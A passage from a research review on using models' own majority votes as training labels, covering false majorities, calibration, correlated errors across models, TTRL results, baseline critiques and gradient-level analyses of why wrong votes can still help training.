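| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 16 | 35% | 51% | 81% | – | Liao and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64 | – | – | – | 63% | Bahuguna |
| Llama-3-8B | 64 | – | – | – | 69% | Bahuguna |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 50 | – | – | 77% | 60% | Ding |
| gpt-4.1-mini | 50 | – | – | 76% | 48% | Ding |
| gpt-4.1 | 50 | – | – | 83% | 52% | Ding |

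These models date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones would have fewer false majorities on the same questions. But the pattern probably carries over to problems that are hard for newer models, which is where a substitute for the answer checker would be most useful. Wu, Tan and colleagues likewise observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions are often in the minority on complex reasoning tasks.

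Voting can improve accuracy even when false majorities are common. On AIME 2024, a single solution from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B was correct 7.7% of the time, while the 16-sample vote was correct 19.2% of the time. On MATH-500, voting raised accuracy from 32.7% to 65.0%. But if the AIME votes were used as training labels, about four out of five would be wrong, though this need not prevent the model from improving.

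### Does a large vote share mean the answer is right?

If the vote share were calibrated, it would match the probability that the majority answer is correct. Among problems where 80% of the samples agree, for example, the majority answer would be right about 80% of the time. Developers could then set aside the problems with small vote shares and trust the rest.

Some evidence is favorable. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (2025) treats good calibration as a built-in advantage of voting on short-answer tasks such as MATH and TriviaQA. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) found that vote share tracked correctness across 36 combinations of models and datasets, though it warns that vote share is not a probability of being correct.

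Agreement is a less reliable sign of correctness on harder questions. Ding's samples came from 53 graduate students, who each wrote their own prompts. Majority answers with larger vote shares were more often correct for every model and benchmark, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, gpt-4.1, was also the most overconfident. On GPQA, its majority answer received 89% of the votes on average but was right for 48% of the questions. Selecting labels with at least 80% agreement would have kept 77% of the cases, and the answer was wrong in 48% of those.

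Prompts and chance can't easily account for this. On 28% of the questions, gpt-4.1 was confidently wrong for every student who ran it, usually two or three students per question. The exact model versions were not recorded, but when Ding repeated part of the comparison with recorded versions on 48 questions, gpt-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than gpt-4.1-mini's did, though the two models were equally accurate. He suggests that training after the initial language modeling may concentrate a model's probability on one answer faster than it makes that answer correct, but he has not tested this.

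When students asked gpt-4.1-mini to reason step by step, the error rate among high-agreement answers on GPQA fell from 39% to 28%. But more reasoning may not always make agreement more trustworthy. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same model weights with a reasoning mode switched on and off, so differences in training could not affect the result. On MATH-500, reasoning reduced the number of distinct answers from 522 to 339. Part of that reduction may reflect higher accuracy, since correct samples all give the same answer to a problem. But if the remaining mistakes also gather on fewer answers, a correct answer given by a minority of samples is less likely to win the vote, and agreement is weaker evidence of correctness. Going from one sample to eight appeared to help the non-reasoning mode three times as much as the reasoning mode.

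Bahuguna's results for small models are worse still. On the questions where Qwen's samples agreed most, its majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right only 28.6% of the time, less often than on the questions where its samples agreed least. He also tried a rule that draws eight samples, accepts their leading answer if at least 75% agree, and otherwise votes over 64. For Qwen, this rule used about 40 samples per question instead of 64, but accuracy stayed at 37%. He says he cannot explain why agreement fails here.

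Token probabilities did not help the vote pick correct answers. Bahuguna compared the probability of the letter that Qwen wrote as its answer with that of the runner-up. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen letter was typically over 700 million times as probable. By the time a solution reaches its answer, the reasoning has nearly always settled the choice, right or wrong. A large gap was slightly more common among correct samples across different questions, but it did not separate correct from incorrect samples of the same question, which are the ones a vote compares.

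The favorable and unfavorable findings are compatible if vote share mainly measures how consistent a model's answers are. Most consistent answers are correct on easier tasks, but many are wrong on tasks near the limit of the model's ability. A developer therefore can't infer much about GPQA from a calibration curve measured on MATH.

### Multiple-choice questions

GPQA questions also differ from mathematics problems in offering only four options, which makes samples more likely to agree by chance. Two random guesses agree one time in four on GPQA, compared with about once in a thousand times on AIME. If 16 samples all guess on a GPQA question, the leading option gets about six votes, so a vote share of nearly 40% can arise without any knowledge.

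Having few options also concentrates the wrong answers. On an open-ended problem, a model that makes a dozen different mistakes may give a dozen different answers, and the correct answer can win with 20% of the votes. With four options, the same mistakes must fall on three wrong answers, and if the model can rule out two of those, nearly all its errors will go to the third. The correct answer can then lose even if the model chooses it more often than chance. For example, a correct option with probability 0.35 does better than random guessing (0.25) but loses to a wrong option with probability 0.50.

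Ding's comparison fits this account. Vote share predicted a correct majority better on AIME (rank correlations of 0.31 to 0.59) than on GPQA (0.20 to 0.38). False majorities were still more common on AIME, because its problems were harder for these models. Ding also shuffled the answer options on GPQA and found that part of the agreement followed an option's position instead of its content.

Step labels have the same problem. Suppose a step is so wrong that the model can only guess afterwards. On a four-option question, each continuation still reaches the target answer with probability 1/4. Under the all-or-nothing rule with eight continuations, the step passes with probability $1 - (3/4)^8$, or about 90%. Using the share of successful continuations as the label is safer, but the step still gets about 0.25 instead of zero. This happens whether the target is a gold answer or a voted one.

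### Would a panel of different models do better?

If samples from one model share its bias, an obvious response is to let several models vote. The benefit depends on how often they make the same mistakes. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) calculates the limit for questions with two options. Suppose that every model errs with probability $\epsilon < 1/2$, and that their errors partly depend on a common factor, with correlation $\rho$ (a different quantity from the $\rho$ above). As the number of models grows, the error rate of the majority approaches

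$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Phi^{-1}(\epsilon)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With $\epsilon = 0.3$ and $\rho = 0.5$, the error rate never falls below 23%, however many models vote. With $\rho = 0.2$, the minimum is 12%. It reaches zero only as the correlation disappears. The minimum is the fraction of questions on which more than half of the models are expected to err, so it corresponds to $\alpha$ for a single model.

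Real models share many errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined multiple-choice questions that both models in a pair got wrong. Among 71 models on HELM, a public leaderboard, the two chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had picked wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 12.7% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also had more correlated errors, even across different developers and architectures, so a panel of the best available models may be less diverse than it looks.

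Random choice is a fairly easy baseline to exceed, though, because some wrong options are tempting to anyone, and two models can choose the same one without having much else in common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter baseline on GPQA Diamond. For each question, it uses the other models' answers to estimate how often two wrong samples would match. Ding also allowed for how often each model gave each answer, and still found more shared errors than expected between the smaller GPT and Claude models, which come from competing companies.

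Sometimes the models agree on the correct answer and the answer key is wrong. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions in MMLU-Pro, a ten-option test, that all 37 of its models had apparently failed. All 37 chose the same "wrong" answer on one question, and 36 did so on six others. The paper attributes this kind of agreement to flaws in the test. Measured rates of false majorities and shared errors therefore include some cases where the models were right, although seven questions out of more than 12,000 could hardly change those rates.

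Kim and colleagues also tried something close to using a pseudo-outcome, grading other models against one model's answers. This key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, which lost marks when they were right and the key was wrong. A panel would reduce these distortions on questions where its members make different mistakes, but when two models both got a HELM question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

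## How are models trained on their own majority answers, and how much do they improve?

*TTRL* used models' own majority answers as training labels. The method, test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), trains a model on a benchmark's problems without their answers and then tests it on the same problems. On AIME problems, about four in five majority answers from a small model such as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B are wrong, but accuracy on AIME 2024 still doubled for that model after training and tripled for the 7-billion-parameter version.

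### One update, step by step

For each problem, the model writes 64 solutions. A program extracts their final answers and counts how often each one appears, and the most frequent answer becomes the pseudo-outcome. A solution gets a reward of 1 if its answer matches the pseudo-outcome and 0 otherwise. To save computation, the algorithm then uses only 32 of the 64 solutions for a GRPO update.

Suppose 24 of the 64 solutions give the answer 18, another 12 give the answer 12, and the remaining 28 give various other answers or none. The majority answer is 18, with a vote share of 0.375. The update makes solutions that give 18 slightly more likely. When the same problem comes up again, the model writes 64 new solutions for a new vote, and 18 will probably have a somewhat larger share.

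*TTRL* repeats this for 10 passes over MATH-500, 30 over AMC and 80 over the 30 problems of AIME 2024, which takes roughly 320,000 sampled solutions for MATH-500 and 154,000 for AIME. The settings matter a good deal. In two runs on AIME 2024 with an unsuitable temperature (the setting that controls how random the sampling is) or batch size, the model failed to learn. The entropy of its output stayed high throughout both runs, which a developer could notice without gold answers. The learning algorithm mattered less. On MATH-500, GRPO, the older PPO and PRIME, an algorithm that rewards the reasoning process as well as the outcome, all improved Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at about the same rate.

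### Fixed votes and renewed votes

Huang and colleagues took majority votes once, before fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned the model on the solutions that matched them. A model that learned those labels perfectly would score the same on the training problems as the initial votes did. TTRL has no such fixed limit, because its labels can change as the model does.

Improvement in a problem's label has to come from training on other problems, because the reward on each problem always favors the answer that currently leads. If 12 leads the correct answer, 18, by a clear margin, training on that problem alone will usually widen the lead. But training on other problems may make the model more careful with algebra, for example, and raise the share of 18 until it overtakes 12. The same process can also turn a correct label into a wrong one.

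Some evidence suggests that the labels do improve. While Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B trained on AMC, the accuracy of its 16-sample vote kept rising along with that of its single solutions. In a more direct test of whether renewing the labels matters, Shafayat and colleagues kept the reinforcement learning but took all the labels from the votes of the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model did about as well as with renewed votes, and training was more stable. Renewing the labels may therefore matter less than two other ways reinforcement learning differs from fine-tuning: it also makes the non-matching solutions less likely, and it trains on solutions from the current model instead of an old batch.

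### Scores on the problems used for training

The table gives the accuracy, in percent, that *TTRL* reports for each model before and after training, with a separate training run for each model and benchmark. Each score is the average accuracy of individual solutions, usually 16 per problem, without voting.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 28.6 → 48.9 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
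| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, without extended reasoning | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | – |
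| Ministral-8B-Instruct | 1.3 → 3.3 | 19.7 → 28.9 | 52.4 → 57.8 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B | 51.7 → 69.2 | 81.6 → 88.9 | 89.6 → 90.9 | – |

These scores are now out of date, and even in 2025 they were not the best available. On AIME, DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, a Llama model that had learned from a strong reasoning model, started with a higher score than Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached after training. How much the models improved, and where they didn't, still matters. The Llama and Mistral models gained much less than the Qwen2.5 models on mathematics. Mistral-Nemo solved almost no AIME problems, so it had almost no correct answers to learn from. On GPQA, no model gained more than five points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B started at 29.1%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so its votes can't have carried much information.

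*TTRL* concludes that the method scales naturally, because larger models produce more accurate votes. The table supports this only weakly. Qwen2.5-32B scored less than three points higher than Qwen2.5-7B on each mathematics benchmark, and the specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat both on AIME by about 16 points. The AIME scores are also noisy, since one problem is worth 3.3 points. In a second evaluation, which took the most likely token at each step instead of sampling, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 20.0% on AIME both before and after training, though the score before training came from another paper's tests.

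*TTRL* makes the surprising claim that a model's single solutions after training are more accurate than its majority vote before training. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, this held on every benchmark tested, with 64 samples per problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AMC, *TTRL* reports a difference of more than 20 points. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Liao and colleagues, who measured the same model's initial vote at about 49%, nearly equal to the accuracy of its single solutions after training. By their figures, the trained model beat the initial vote on MATH-500 (73.0% against 65.0%) but not on AIME (15.8% against 19.2%). At least for the smallest model, then, the claim depends on which paper's baseline is used. The two papers may have sampled the votes differently.

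*TTRL* also compared votes with gold answers by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with the correct answers supplied. Accuracy rose along nearly the same curve as it did with majority votes. This is a demanding comparison because training on a test set's answers is about the most efficient way to raise a model's score on it. Some later experiments found a larger gap. *TRUER* (2026) adds a second model that corrects vote-based rewards, and in all nine of its configurations, accuracy came closer than plain TTRL's to the level reached with gold answers. The correction closed about two thirds of the gap for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500 and 38.5% for Qwen3-1.7B on AMC problems.

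### How much of the gain comes from finishing in time?

MATH-500 sorts its problems into five levels of difficulty, and *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on each level separately.

| Level | Accuracy before → after (%) | Average length before → after (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 25.9 → 71.2 | 2,339 → 624 |
| 2 | 33.0 → 76.2 | 2,125 → 614 |
| 3 | 36.3 → 76.3 | 2,121 → 672 |
| 4 | 32.5 → 58.7 | 1,775 → 784 |
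| 5 (hardest) | 22.3 → 39.2 | 1,751 → 985 |

The gain from training shrinks from 45 points at level 1, the easiest, to 17 at level 5, which *TTRL* attributes to the model knowing too little about the harder problems. But before training, the model scored lower on level 1 than on levels 2 to 4, and it wrote its longest solutions for level 1. After training, solution length increased with difficulty, as one would expect. This suggests that weak mathematics was not the untrained model's main limitation.

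Generation stopped at 3,072 tokens, and a solution that hits this limit before stating its answer normally earns nothing. *TTRL* does not give the share of solutions that hit the limit, but the average lengths allow a rough estimate. Suppose the solutions that finished before training were about as long as those after it, or 624 tokens at level 1. For the overall average to be 2,339, the share that ran to the limit must have been

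$$\frac{2339 - 624}{3072 - 624} \approx 0.70.$$

If only 30% of solutions finished and 25.9% of all solutions were correct, about 86% of the finished ones were correct, which is higher than the 71.2% after training. At level 5, the same calculation gives 37% unfinished and 35% accuracy among the finished ones, compared with 39.2% after training. More solutions finishing in time could therefore account for nearly the whole gain.

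The estimate probably overstates the effect. Finished solutions may have been longer before training than after it, and they probably came more often from problems that were easy for the model. A solution can also state the right answer and then continue until it reaches the limit. Still, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) also found evidence of the effect. On MATH-500, it found repetition at the end of up to about 40% of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's responses and about 20% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's, and noted that this could keep a response from reaching a final answer. Putting one worked example in the prompt raised the 7B model's score from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training.

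Unfinished solutions harm a majority vote less than they harm average accuracy. If 30% of 64 solutions finish, about 19 answers remain, and on an easy problem most of them will be right. The vote then gives a correct label even though a single solution usually fails, and the reward favors solutions short enough to reach that answer. Training with gold answers also favors shorter solutions. *PAEC* (2026), which trained with an answer checker under the same 3,072-token limit, describes this effect as an implicit selection against long responses. About a tenth of its responses hit the limit at first, and fewer did as training went on.

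A reward can improve mathematics scores even if it doesn't use answers. *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) rewarded a model only for the format and length of its solutions, and the model's accuracy rose. With one version of the length reward, however, more than half of the responses exceeded the length limit by training step 54, and performance suffered badly.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu made a broader criticism of seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They argued that in most of them the untrained models had scored too low because of prompt formats, sampling settings or answer extraction, so part of the reported gain could be had without training. In the discussion of the LessWrong version of their critique, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, they cited three other evaluations in which untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored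 about 64% on MATH-500. *TTRL* started from 46.7%, so its gain would be about 19 points instead of 37 if measured from 64%. A reader objected that a better test setup might also raise the scores after training, which would preserve the gain. Chandak and colleagues agreed that all the models should ideally go through the same evaluation, but said that the trained models were not publicly available.

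*Spurious Rewards*, a 2025 paper by Rulin Shao and colleagues, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several kinds of reward. Gold answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 28.8 points, majority votes by 26.5, and random rewards by 21.4. The near-tie between votes and gold answers is much less impressive given that random rewards produced most of the same gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated part of this experiment and found that the apparent gains mostly restored the accuracy the model already had without the prompt template. The paper suggests that the model had memorized some of the test problems.

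These shortcuts don't seem to work on Llama models, so their results are more informative. *Reasoning or Memorization?* found that random rewards did little for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct or made it worse. TTRL raised the same model from 48.6% to 63.7% on MATH-500. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct ended only about 2% of its responses in repetition, and TTRL still raised it from 43.9% to 61.6%. DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B had a limit of 32,768 tokens and gained 17.5 points on AIME, though from only four solutions per problem. These gains are smaller than TTRL's best-known ones, but they are better evidence that the models learned from the votes themselves.

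### Training on other unlabeled problems

Training on the test problems makes sense when those are the problems somebody wants solved, but it doesn't show whether the model would do better on new ones. Shafayat and colleagues tested this with a method they call Self-Rewarded Training. It is close to TTRL, but it uses all 32 solutions to a problem for both the vote and the update. The vote excludes solutions without an extractable answer, and the algorithm skips a problem if all of its solutions lack one.

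They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems without using the answers: 12,000 from MATH, 919 from the AIME competitions of 1983 to 2023, and 17,398 from DAPO, a harder collection drawn mainly from a competition training site. They then averaged its scores on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC. Whichever set the model trained on, its accuracy about doubled at its peak. With MATH and the old AIME problems, that peak essentially matched the peak of a model trained on gold answers. With DAPO, the model at first improved about as fast as one trained on gold answers, but its accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 updates, at about 75% of the gold-trained model's final performance, and then fell.

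Stopping at the peak requires some known answers. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO with its answers and found that this was enough to choose a good stopping point, because accuracy peaked at nearly the same time on all the test sets. In a second series of experiments, with Qwen3-14B-Base, training on MATH was again stable, training on the old AIME problems gave mixed results, and training on DAPO again led to a decline.

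They also trained directly on test problems and compared the majority vote before and after training. This is a stricter comparison than *TTRL*'s, since anyone who can sample 32 solutions can take a majority vote without training. Training improved the vote modestly, with larger gains on larger test sets. Much of the benefit of test-time training may therefore come from making a single solution about as good as a vote, which saves computation when the model answers many similar problems.

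Gains from training on test problems carry over to other problems. *TTRL* trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark at a time and found improvements on the others. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained several models on half of MATH-500, and the models scored almost the same on both halves. Their method does use one labeled example, to teach the answer format before the majority-vote training starts.

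*TTRL* takes the transfer as a sign that the model has learned something general. Wang and Heckel agree that the model isn't overfitting, but they think it mostly becomes familiar with the task. The reported scores of fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 27 points above the base model's. When Wang and Heckel gave the base model and its fine-tuned versions the same majority-vote training, the difference nearly vanished. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 kept its lead, so the training doesn't push every model to the same score. On this view, training on votes can match training on gold answers because a base model learns little new mathematics from either. Learning to finish a solution and put the answer in the right place would transfer to new problems just as well as better reasoning would.

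### Later replications

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) ran TTRL on three models in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, using the original 64 votes and 32 training samples. The scores are again percent accuracy before and after training on the test problems.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 4.7 → 13.3 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 20.6 → 31.3 | 43.9 → 52.1 |
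| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 18.1 → 20.0 | 6.4 → 15.6 | 43.6 → 52.4 | 77.2 → 81.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3.3 → 36.7 | 1.8 → 33.3 | 19.3 → 71.4 | 52.9 → 89.1 |

The method improved accuracy in 11 of the 12 cases, but the gains varied widely. Qwen3-4B's large gains started from suspiciously low scores, given that the 8-billion-parameter model in the same series started at 26.9% on AIME 2024 in *TTRL*'s tests. An output limit or formatting problem may have lowered Qwen3-4B's starting scores. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already been trained extensively after its initial language modeling, gained less than four points on MATH-500. Llama's gain on MATH-500 was about half what *TTRL* had reported from the same starting score. Llama's scores after training on AIME 2024 and AMC match *TTRL*'s to the decimal, which would be unlikely for separate runs, so they may not be independent confirmation.

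Lin and colleagues also tracked individual problems from AIME 2025 and MATH-500 through training. Across the three models, 44.5% of the problems were ones the model could already solve and solved more consistently after training. Only 0.7% went from unsolved to solved. This fits the evidence on finishing and format. A model's score can rise a lot while the set of problems it can solve hardly grows.

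Majority-vote training does not always improve a model. In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), it lowered Qwen3-1.7B-Base's accuracy from 44.0% to 2.4%. He et al. found that training on small test sets is comparatively safe, but that on larger ones the gains are eventually lost.

No published experiment seems to have used reinforcement learning with repeated majority votes on a model larger than *TTRL*'s largest, which has 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a far larger model, PaLM, but on fixed votes.

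## Why can training succeed when many majority answers are wrong?

*TTRL* tracked the majority votes of Qwen2.5-Math-7B while the model trained on AIME 2024. Label accuracy, the fraction of problems on which the majority answer was correct, was only 37% at the start. Reward accuracy, the fraction of individual solutions that received the same reward the gold answer would have given them, was 92%. During training, label accuracy rarely rose above 50%, while reward accuracy stayed above 75% and the model's benchmark score tripled. *TTRL* attributes the success of training on such hard problems mainly to the high reward accuracy. However, that measure is less informative than it looks.

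### How most rewards can be right when most labels are wrong

Suppose that a false majority has vote share $m$ and the correct answer has share $c$. Solutions that give the majority answer earn 1 and should have earned 0. Solutions that give the correct answer earn 0 and should have earned 1. All the others are wrong and earn 0, as they should. The reward accuracy on that problem is therefore

$$1 - m - c.$$

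If the majority answer is correct, every reward is right. If it is wrong, a solution with a different wrong answer still correctly gets zero, which *TTRL* calls a "lucky hit". For a whole benchmark with label accuracy $L$, the reward accuracy is $1 - (1-L)(m+c)$, where $m$ and $c$ are the average shares of solutions that give the majority answer and the correct answer on problems with a wrong majority. A label accuracy of 37% and a reward accuracy of 92% imply that $m+c$ is about 0.13, so about 87% of the solutions to those problems gave neither answer. This fits *TTRL*'s observation that the untrained model's most frequent answer made up only 16.6% of its predictions.

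The reward accuracy was high mostly because the model was wrong in many different ways. The untrained model solved about 13% of the problems, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would have been right about 87% of the time, but the model would have learned nothing. If a model gave 64 different wrong answers to a problem, one of them would win the vote arbitrarily and the other 63 would correctly get a reward of 0, making the reward accuracy 63/64, or 98%.

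When the majority answer is wrong, every positive reward goes to a wrong solution. If that answer's share of the solutions is $m = 1/6$, close to *TTRL*'s 16.6%, GRPO gives each rewarded solution an advantage of about +2.24 and every other solution, including the correct ones, about −0.45. A smaller false majority raises reward accuracy but also increases the advantage of each wrongly rewarded solution. Reward accuracy counts all errors equally, so it cannot explain why the update helps.

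### Errors that cancel across problems

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, argue that the effect of a wrong label depends on the rest of the batch. For each problem, the training algorithm computes a gradient, the direction to change the model's parameters to make the rewarded solutions more likely. It adds up the gradients of all the problems in a batch, often hundreds, and then changes the parameters once. Each wrong majority vote adds an error to this sum. These errors largely cancel if they point in unrelated directions but add up if they share a direction.

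Let $G_{\text{gold}}$ be the summed gradient with gold answers and $G_{\text{vote}}$ the one with majority answers, both computed from the same solutions. The two differ only because of the problems with false majorities. Wilson and colleagues split the difference into two parts:

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{gold}} + E_\perp$$

The shrinkage $\beta$ is the fraction of the gold update that the votes fail to deliver. It acts much like a lower learning rate. The misdirection $E_\perp$ is the part of the vote update at right angles to the gold update, so it changes where the model goes. Its relative size is $R_\perp = \|E_\perp\| / \|G_{\text{gold}}\|$. For a batch of $B$ problems, of which a fraction $\varepsilon$ have false majorities,

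$$R_\perp^2 = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}.$$

Here $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of one problem's misdirected error and gold gradient. The alignments $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the gold gradients, respectively, point in the same direction across problems. A sum of unrelated vectors grows with the square root of their number, while a sum of vectors with a shared direction eventually grows in proportion to their number. If $\rho_e = 0$, the gold signal outgrows the errors, and $R_\perp$ falls toward zero in large batches, however many labels are wrong. If $\rho_e$ is positive, $R_\perp$ approaches $\varepsilon\,(s_e/s_g)\sqrt{\rho_e/\rho_g}$, and a larger batch cannot reduce it further.

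The example below assumes that half the majority answers are wrong, errors and gold gradients have the same typical size, $\rho_g = 0.02$, and there is no shrinkage. It gives the cosine between the vote update and the gold update, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

| Problems in the batch | Cosine if errors are unrelated ($\rho_e = 0$) | Cosine if errors share a direction ($\rho_e = 0.02$) |
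|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 64 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 256 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| 1,024 | 0.99 | 0.89 |

### Gradient measurements on five models

To test whether real vote errors share a direction, Wilson and colleagues sampled 16 solutions per problem from five models on DeepScaleR, a set of 29,000 mathematics problems. They stored a compressed gradient for every solution, which let them compute the update under any reward from the same solutions. Most of each gradient is specific to its problem, so even two gold updates from different halves of the problems are far from parallel. A vote update can be expected to agree with a gold update at most as closely as those two agree with each other.

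| Model | Gold and gold | Vote and gold | Cosine corrected for sampling noise (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.998 (0.988–1.006) |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.999 (0.965–1.043) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.010 (0.968–1.021) |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.997 (0.921–1.072) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.44 | 0.40 | 1.013 (0.940–1.073) |

The last column estimates the cosine between the two updates for very large batches. (The estimate can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot.) The results are consistent with votes and gold answers producing updates in the same direction, though for the Llama models the intervals also include an angle of about 20 degrees.

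For Qwen3-4B-Base, the gold gradients of different problems had an average cosine of 0.022 where the majority was correct and 0.0066 where it was wrong. For the vote errors, the averages were 0.0004 and 0.0002, no higher than with random rewards. The gold gradients' small alignment is enough for their shared part to outweigh the part specific to each problem over a few dozen problems.

A problem's own label also had little effect on how training changed the model's output on that problem. In batches of 64 or more, the problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. By a first-order estimate, the update from majority-vote labels still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

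These comparisons leave out problems on which the 16 solutions were all right or all wrong, because such problems contribute nothing to the gold update. A vote may still reward some of the solutions when all are wrong. When Wilson and colleagues included these problems for Qwen3-4B-Base, the noise-corrected cosine was still 0.985, but the misdirection in a batch rose from 0.43 to 0.75 of the gold update. Weak models will often get every solution to a hard problem wrong, so they need larger batches for the errors to cancel.

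That makes the account a poor fit for *TTRL*'s result on AIME 2024, which raised the question. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, whereas the shared part of the gold gradients began to dominate at 37 to 66 problems in the three models for which Wilson and colleagues estimated it. *TTRL* also went through the same 30 problems 80 times, and they expect errors to accumulate when training keeps returning to the same problems. Their account is more convincing for large, varied training sets. It applies there even when most majority answers are wrong, since Qwen3-4B-Base's majority answer was correct on only about a third of the DeepScaleR problems.

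### Random errors and errors that follow a rule

Wilson and colleagues also deliberately corrupted gold rewards. If each reward flips independently with probability $\varepsilon$, its expected value changes from $r$ to $(1-2\varepsilon)r + \varepsilon$. Subtracting the group's average removes the constant, so the expected update is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the gold update. With a flip probability of 30%, the expected update is 40% as large as the gold update and points in the same direction.

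In a second version, they flipped the same share of rewards by a rule, taking rewards from the longest correct solutions and giving them to the shortest incorrect ones. This favors short solutions on every problem. The table gives the noise-corrected cosine with the gold update for Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

| Share of rewards flipped | Flipped at random | Flipped by the length rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
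| 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

When the rule flips 30% of the rewards, the update points slightly away from the gold update. Majority voting gave the wrong reward to 7.5% of the same solutions, and its update had a cosine of 0.997 with the gold update. Rewarding agreement with the answer of one randomly chosen solution gave a cosine of 0.961, because it favors frequent answers on every problem, including those where the majority is right.

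Shared errors do not always do this much damage. An off-the-shelf reward model's errors were more aligned than those of the length rule, yet its cosine was 0.982. The damage depends on the size of the errors as well as their alignment, as the formula for misdirection implies.

### Gold answers still train the better model

Nearly identical updates can still produce models of different quality after many steps. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on the same DeepScaleR batches of 256 problems, once with majority votes as labels and once with gold answers. After 20 steps, accuracy on MATH-500, measured by a 64-sample vote, had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with vote training and to 84.5% with gold answers. Doubling the batch size for vote training did not close the gap in a test after ten steps, so imperfect cancellation within a batch is probably not the main cause.

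Errors may instead build up from step to step. The vote errors from different training steps had an average cosine of 0.03, compared with 0.001 for random rewards and 0.40 for gold gradients. The sum of the vote errors grew slightly faster than a random walk would. But these measurements cover only nine steps of one run, and Wilson and colleagues do not claim that the measurements explain the whole gap.

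Vote training corrected some wrong majority answers on new problems. Among the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, the untrained model's majority answer was wrong on 66. After 20 training steps, it was right on 13 of those and had become wrong on only three of the other 68. Almost none of these problems were in the training set, so the improvement must have come from training on other problems.

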